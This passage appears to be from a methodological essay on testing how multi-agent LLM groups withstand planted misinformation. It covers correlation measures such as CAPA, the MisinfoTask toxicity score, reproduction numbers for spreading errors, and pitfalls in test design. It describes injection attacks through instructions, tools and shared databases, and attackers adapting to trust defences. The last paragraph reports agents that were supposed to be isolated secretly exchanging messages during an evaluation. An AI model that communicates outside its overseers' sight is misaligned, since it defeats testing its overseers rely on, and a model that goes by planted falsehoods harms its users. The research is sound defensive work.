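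Scoring a stalled decision as a wrong answer hides whether a group accepted the falsehood or failed to agree. Seven agents that must answer yes or no can't tie, so they never stall, but other groups do. In the experiment on moved objects in *When Truth Is Distributed*, 309 of the 360 groups with a liar had no majority for the right location. About half of those settled on the false location, and the rest reached no majority for any location. Grok-4.5 looks the most vulnerable when measured by lost accuracy, but not when measured by the liar's successes. Its share of groups with a truthful majority fell by 79 percentage points, compared with an average of 58. But its votes for the false location rose by 38 points, slightly less than the 44 points for each of the other two models, a difference that could be chance.

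Becker and colleagues scored unresolved ties and unreadable answers as wrong. In their five-agent debates, one model seemed to do better when the last speaker decided than when the group voted, but most of that advantage came from votes the scoring program couldn't read.

### Recovery after correction

One measure of recovery is the share of lost accuracy that a correction restores. If two of the seven agents believe the falsehood and one of them then accepts a correction, accuracy rises from 52.8 to 74.4 per cent, which restores 62 per cent of the loss.

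Some published recovery measures are harder to interpret. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists one that divides the number of tasks on which an agent recovered from an error by the total number of multi-step tasks. An agent that makes errors on 10 of 100 tasks and recovers every time scores 10 per cent. An agent that makes errors on 60 and recovers on 30 scores 30 per cent, even though it fails 30 tasks and the first agent fails none. Dividing by the number of tasks with errors would give 100 and 50 per cent.

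Consistent results across runs don't show how often an agent succeeds. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of single agents that compare which recovery action comes out best in repeated runs. If every action fails, they all tie at zero in every run, so the agent looks stable. The paper also proves that two actions with success rates of 90 and 80 per cent produce the same pattern of winners as two with rates of 20 and 10 per cent, however many trials there are. This is because swapping successes with failures turns 90 and 80 into 10 and 20, and the gap between the two actions behaves the same way.

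A recovery test should also distinguish between removing a source and correcting what it said. In the moved-object experiment, 273 honest agents across 120 groups still cited a departed liar's testimony after three rounds of discussion, and 197 of them accepted it.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

The exposure curve depends on how independent the agents' errors are, so a test should measure that too. Suppose two models answer ten four-option questions:

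| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Model 1 | A | B | C | D | A | B | D | A | C | D |
| Model 2 | A | B | C | D | B | C | D | A | C | A |

Model 1 is right on six questions and Model 2 on four. They give the same answer on seven.

The double-fault rate is the share of all questions that both models get wrong, here four out of ten, or 40 per cent. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. The rate includes questions where the models give different wrong answers, such as question 10, and it rises whenever the models get weaker.

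Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In this example, they do so three out of four times, or 75 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The measure doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong, so two models that were both wrong on only four of ten thousand questions could get the same score.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from how often each model uses each letter:

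κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Model 1 answers A three times, B twice, C twice and D three times, while Model 2 answers A three times, B twice, C three times and D twice. The agreement expected by chance is therefore (9 + 4 + 6 + 6)/100, or 0.25. The observed agreement is 0.7, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.60. Kappa doesn't take into account which answers are correct, so two models that are usually right will score high even if they never make the same mistake.

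Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct this. It uses the same formula as kappa, but bases the expected agreement on accuracy. If the models are right with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂ and each question has *K* options,

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(K − 1).

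The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right, and the second is the chance that they make the same mistake. In the example, expected agreement is 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32, so CAPA is (0.7 − 0.32)/0.68 ≈ 0.56.

The difference from kappa is clearer with two better models that are each right on nine questions out of ten and err on different ones:

| Measure | Models 1 and 2 | Two accurate models |
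|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 70% | 80% |
| Double-fault rate | 40% | 0% |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 75% | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | about 0.73 |
| CAPA | 0.56 | −0.07 |

Kappa makes the accurate models look more redundant than the weak ones, although the accurate models never fail together. CAPA correctly gives the accurate models a score slightly below zero.

Even two unrelated models can score above zero on CAPA if the same questions are hard for both or the same wrong options mislead both. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for misleading options by measuring how often other models that missed the same question chose the same wrong answer. It counts a pair as unusually similar only if the pair agrees more often than that.

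The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, while the simple version counts only the chosen answers. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models prefer the same option on both of two questions but with different confidence, and their full CAPA is only 0.21. If agents always give their most likely answer, these two models would never disagree in a vote, so the simple version predicts such a vote better.

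All these measures compare two models at a time. Groups with the same pairwise correlation can have very different majority accuracy, so testers should also publish how many agents were wrong on each question.

### The share that at least one member gets right

Some studies also report how often at least one member of the group was right. For seven independent agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time, this figure is 1 − 0.3⁷, or 99.98 per cent, while a majority vote is right 87.4 per cent of the time. Manrique and colleagues attribute the equivalent 14-point gap in their test to correlated errors. Correlation explains only part of such a gap, since the seven independent agents also have a gap of 12.6 points.

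Better voting could not reach the higher figure, because once the group is split, choosing the member that is right means answering the question itself. Even with coin tosses, at least one of seven would give the right answer to the helmet question 99.2 per cent of the time.

The figure is even less informative for large groups. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions and found only 160 that every model got wrong, so at least one model was right on almost 99 per cent. If every question had ten options, at least one of 37 random guessers would be right on about 98 per cent.

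The chance that at least one agent is right is an upper limit on the accuracy of any rule that picks one of the members' answers, and a group with a reliable checker can reach it. But it barely measures resilience. When three of the seven helmet agents always vote for the falsehood, the majority's accuracy falls from 87.4 to 24 per cent, while the chance that at least one agent is right falls only from 99.98 to 99.2 per cent.

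### A score for misinformation toxicity

Many agents do work that has no single right answer, such as writing a plan. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MisinfoTask, a test for such work. It has 108 tasks, each with a false claim and four to eight arguments for it. In one task, the agents must write a strategy to raise a country's share of renewable energy, and the false claim is that wind power needs far more land than any other renewable source.

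Three to six agents divide up the task and work on it for five rounds, then another agent writes the conclusion. The experimenters insert false material into one agent's instructions, into a tool it uses, or into a database all the agents share. GPT-4o rates how far the conclusion reflects the false claim, from 0 to 10, and the average rating is called misinformation toxicity. A separate measure, the success rate, is the share of conclusions that match a reference solution closely enough.

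Across the three attacks, average toxicity rose from 1.28 to 4.71 and the success rate fell from 87.5 to 67.7 per cent. The clean score of 1.28 isn't zero because the judge may give anything from 0 to 2 when the false claim had no influence. An average near 5 could mean either that every conclusion was partly contaminated or that half were fully contaminated and the rest not at all.

Toxicity is useful only alongside the success rate, because it is a poor guide to whether the group still did its job. When the attackers altered one agent's instructions, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same toxicity, 4.94 and 4.96, but success rates of 67.7 and 83.8 per cent. A defence that cuts links to suspicious agents lowered GPT-4o's average toxicity from 4.90 to 4.04, but its success rate also fell slightly, from 67.1 to 65.6 per cent.

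The judge may also add errors. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). In the MisinfoTask tests, two of the four models came from the same family as the judge. A sample of human ratings would show whether this affected the results.

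### A reproduction number for errors

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects while almost everyone is still susceptible. An outbreak tends to grow if the number is above 1 and to die out if it is below. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapt this to a false claim, treating an agent as infected once it repeats the claim as true. If every agent has *d* neighbours, the number is

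R = q × τ × d,

where τ is how many times an infected agent exposes each neighbour before it is corrected, on average, and *q* is the chance that an exposed agent goes on to repeat the claim. If agents differ, a table lists how many infections each agent is expected to cause in each other agent, and R is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections eventually multiply at each step.

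More neighbours help an agent check a claim but also help errors spread. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, each of 32 agents is right 65 per cent of the time and takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. To be right 90 per cent of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12 and *q* = 1/3, R is 0.64 with 16 neighbours and 1.20 with 30. If *q* is 2/3, R is 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no network is both accurate enough and safe. This result depends on each new link carrying new messages. If agents instead divide a fixed number of messages among their neighbours, extra links do not change R.

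The calculation also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. In Turkmen and colleagues' bell-curve model, such agents could not reach 90 per cent accuracy with a hidden correlation above about 0.09, however many neighbours they had. In the medical test, even models from different developers had correlations well above that.

Niu and colleagues tested the idea on six copies of Grok 4.3 with 36 invented questions. Each agent saw a reliability figure of between 74 and 90 per cent for its own source and 80 per cent for a peer's false report. The first false report convinced an average of 0.67 agents with two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. But the model followed the higher figure in all 420 decisions, so the experimenters' choice of figures determined which agents would believe the claim. The test confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't show how readily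 agents believe false claims in ordinary use.

It also shows why a threshold of R = 1 means little in a small group. In the fully connected network, the first false report convinced 1.67 agents on average. But in the 12 questions the researchers followed to the end, the claim never spread beyond the first step, because it had already reached every agent that would accept it. In their simulations with 32 agents, the chance that at least seven would repeat the claim rose from 4.6 per cent at R = 0.64 to 19.6 per cent at R = 1.20, with no sudden jump at R = 1.

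A reproduction number (R) would be more informative if researchers estimated it from real messages. *When Truth Is Distributed* shows that claims can be traced through messages. Among agents that relied on only one of the two key testimonies, the false one had passed through an average of 2.7 steps by the last round, compared with 1.3 for the true one. Even a well-measured R describes only spread from agent to agent, so it could be zero in a group that is wrong because all seven agents read the same false page at the outset.

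### What can make a test misleading

A group may look resilient only because the attack was weak, and an attack's strength depends heavily on which model writes the false passages. On common-sense questions, false passages lowered the accuracy of a single gpt-oss-120B agent by 24 percentage points when Llama-3.3 wrote them and by 49 when GLM-4.7 did. Selecting the most effective passages, as Becker and colleagues did for their debates, gives a better idea of the worst case but overstates the harm from an average falsehood. Testers should also let the attacker adapt to the defence, since Abedini and colleagues' trust scores worked well until the attacker learned how to earn high ones.

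Models may have memorised the test questions. Becker and colleagues took their questions from public collections published between 2018 and 2021, which could easily be in the models' training data. An agent that remembers the answer will probably resist a false passage better than it would on a new question. Invented questions avoid this problem, but they also prevent agents from using the background knowledge that normally helps them spot a falsehood. A test that includes both kinds of question can show how much that knowledge helps.

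Small tests can't locate the threshold precisely. On 100 questions, an accuracy of 74.4 per cent is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the tester couldn't tell whether seven agents with one misinformed member did better than a clean agent at 70 per cent. Separating the two would take roughly 800 questions if the results were unrelated. Using the same questions for both usually reduces that number, because hard questions lower both scores. Repeated runs also help, but Becker and colleagues ran the debates with zero or two misinformed agents only once. Missing results are another problem. The 83.75 per cent success rate in MisinfoTask can't come from 108 tasks, or from three full runs of them, so some tasks must be missing from that figure.

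Finally, a baseline of independent agents is valid only if the agents are separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during a test. A tester can check for this by recording all network and file access. The tester can also plant a different harmless code word in each agent's material and search the other agents' answers for it. Agents that pass may still share mistakes from training, which the tester can detect by comparing their double-fault rate with the rate expected from independent errors.
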